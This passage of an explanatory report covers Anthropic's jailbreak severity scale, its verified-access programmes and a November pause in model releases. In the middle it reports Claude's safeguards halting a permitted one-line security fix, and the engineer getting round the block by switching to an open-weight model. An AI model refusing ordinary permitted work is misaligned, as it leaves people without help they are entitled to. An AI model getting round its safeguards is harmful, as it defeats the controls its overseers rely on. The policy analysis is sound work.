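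Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

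Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored highly, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result would provide no capability gain and would rate CJS-0.

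If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report, Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0. The scale might not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides would first have had to agree on the capability gain, which was more or less what they disagreed about. With a shared scale, they would at least have known which test to run.

Measuring against tools already available has another drawback. Once one company's model provides a dangerous ability, a jailbreak that gets the same ability from any other model scores zero. Each company could then truthfully call its own jailbreaks harmless because of its competitors' weak safeguards. The rule is still reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government that wants to know how dangerous AI models are as a group would need a fixed baseline.

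### Verified users and their objections

Anthropic gives vetted professionals access to models with fewer restrictions, much as OpenAI does through Daybreak. Anthropic runs one programme for security work and another for the life sciences.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized access. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It reviews every application for Specialized access with the US government. Individuals can get only Defense access, even if they look for software flaws professionally.

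Anthropic may reject an organisation because of where it operates or whom it serves. It is more cautious, for example, with those that work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Approved members may use the models on their own code and systems, but they need separate approval to do security work for clients. A small consultancy that tests other companies' websites would have to pass two reviews.

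The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it announced Fable 5.1. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The biologists whom the August update left out will depend on how quickly the program grows.

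Some users think they shouldn't have to apply for permission. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy ways to make a product more secure. Claude found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work after the engineer told it to go ahead. The engineer objected to showing a passport and waiting several days, with no guarantee of approval, for permission to protect a service they already controlled.

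The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and used it to demonstrate the problem, then to help fix it and check the fix. According to the post, criminals can make the same switch, so the restrictions mainly slow down defenders.

Most of this complaint seems fair. Anthropic lists fixing simple flaws in one's own code as a benign use, so the classifier probably made a mistake by the company's own standard. Proving that a flaw is exploitable is more sensitive, but it is also how an engineer finds out whether a fix has worked. A week-long review is too slow to be much use to someone who has a security problem now.

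The argument about criminals is strongest for flaws that GLM 5.3 can find, and weaker for flaws that only the strongest models can find, the ones Anthropic most wants to keep from attackers. Organisations with an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it in the programme, so the engineer's complaint that members must give up any exemption is not quite right. However, an engineer without an exemption will have to let Anthropic store the data.

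The list of benign uses also differs from what Anthropic tells applicants. In July, the company classed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign. In October, it warned that malware analysis might trigger the classifiers on its generally available models and told professionals to apply for verification if it did. Professionals would then use verification to get around the classifiers' mistakes as well as to unlock restricted work.

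### The November pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further safety measures on 30 November, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

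In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, separate from the pause on releases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that the delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

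Anthropic released Fable 5 early behind very broad filters and narrowed them later. It is now holding new models back while it works on the filters. Widening the safety margin would have been quicker, but Fable 5 had started out blocking almost everything in biology, which left little room to widen it there. Anthropic also needs a better classifier to catch a harmful request that the current one scores at 0.05, because a margin wide enough to block it would put the threshold far below what users would tolerate.
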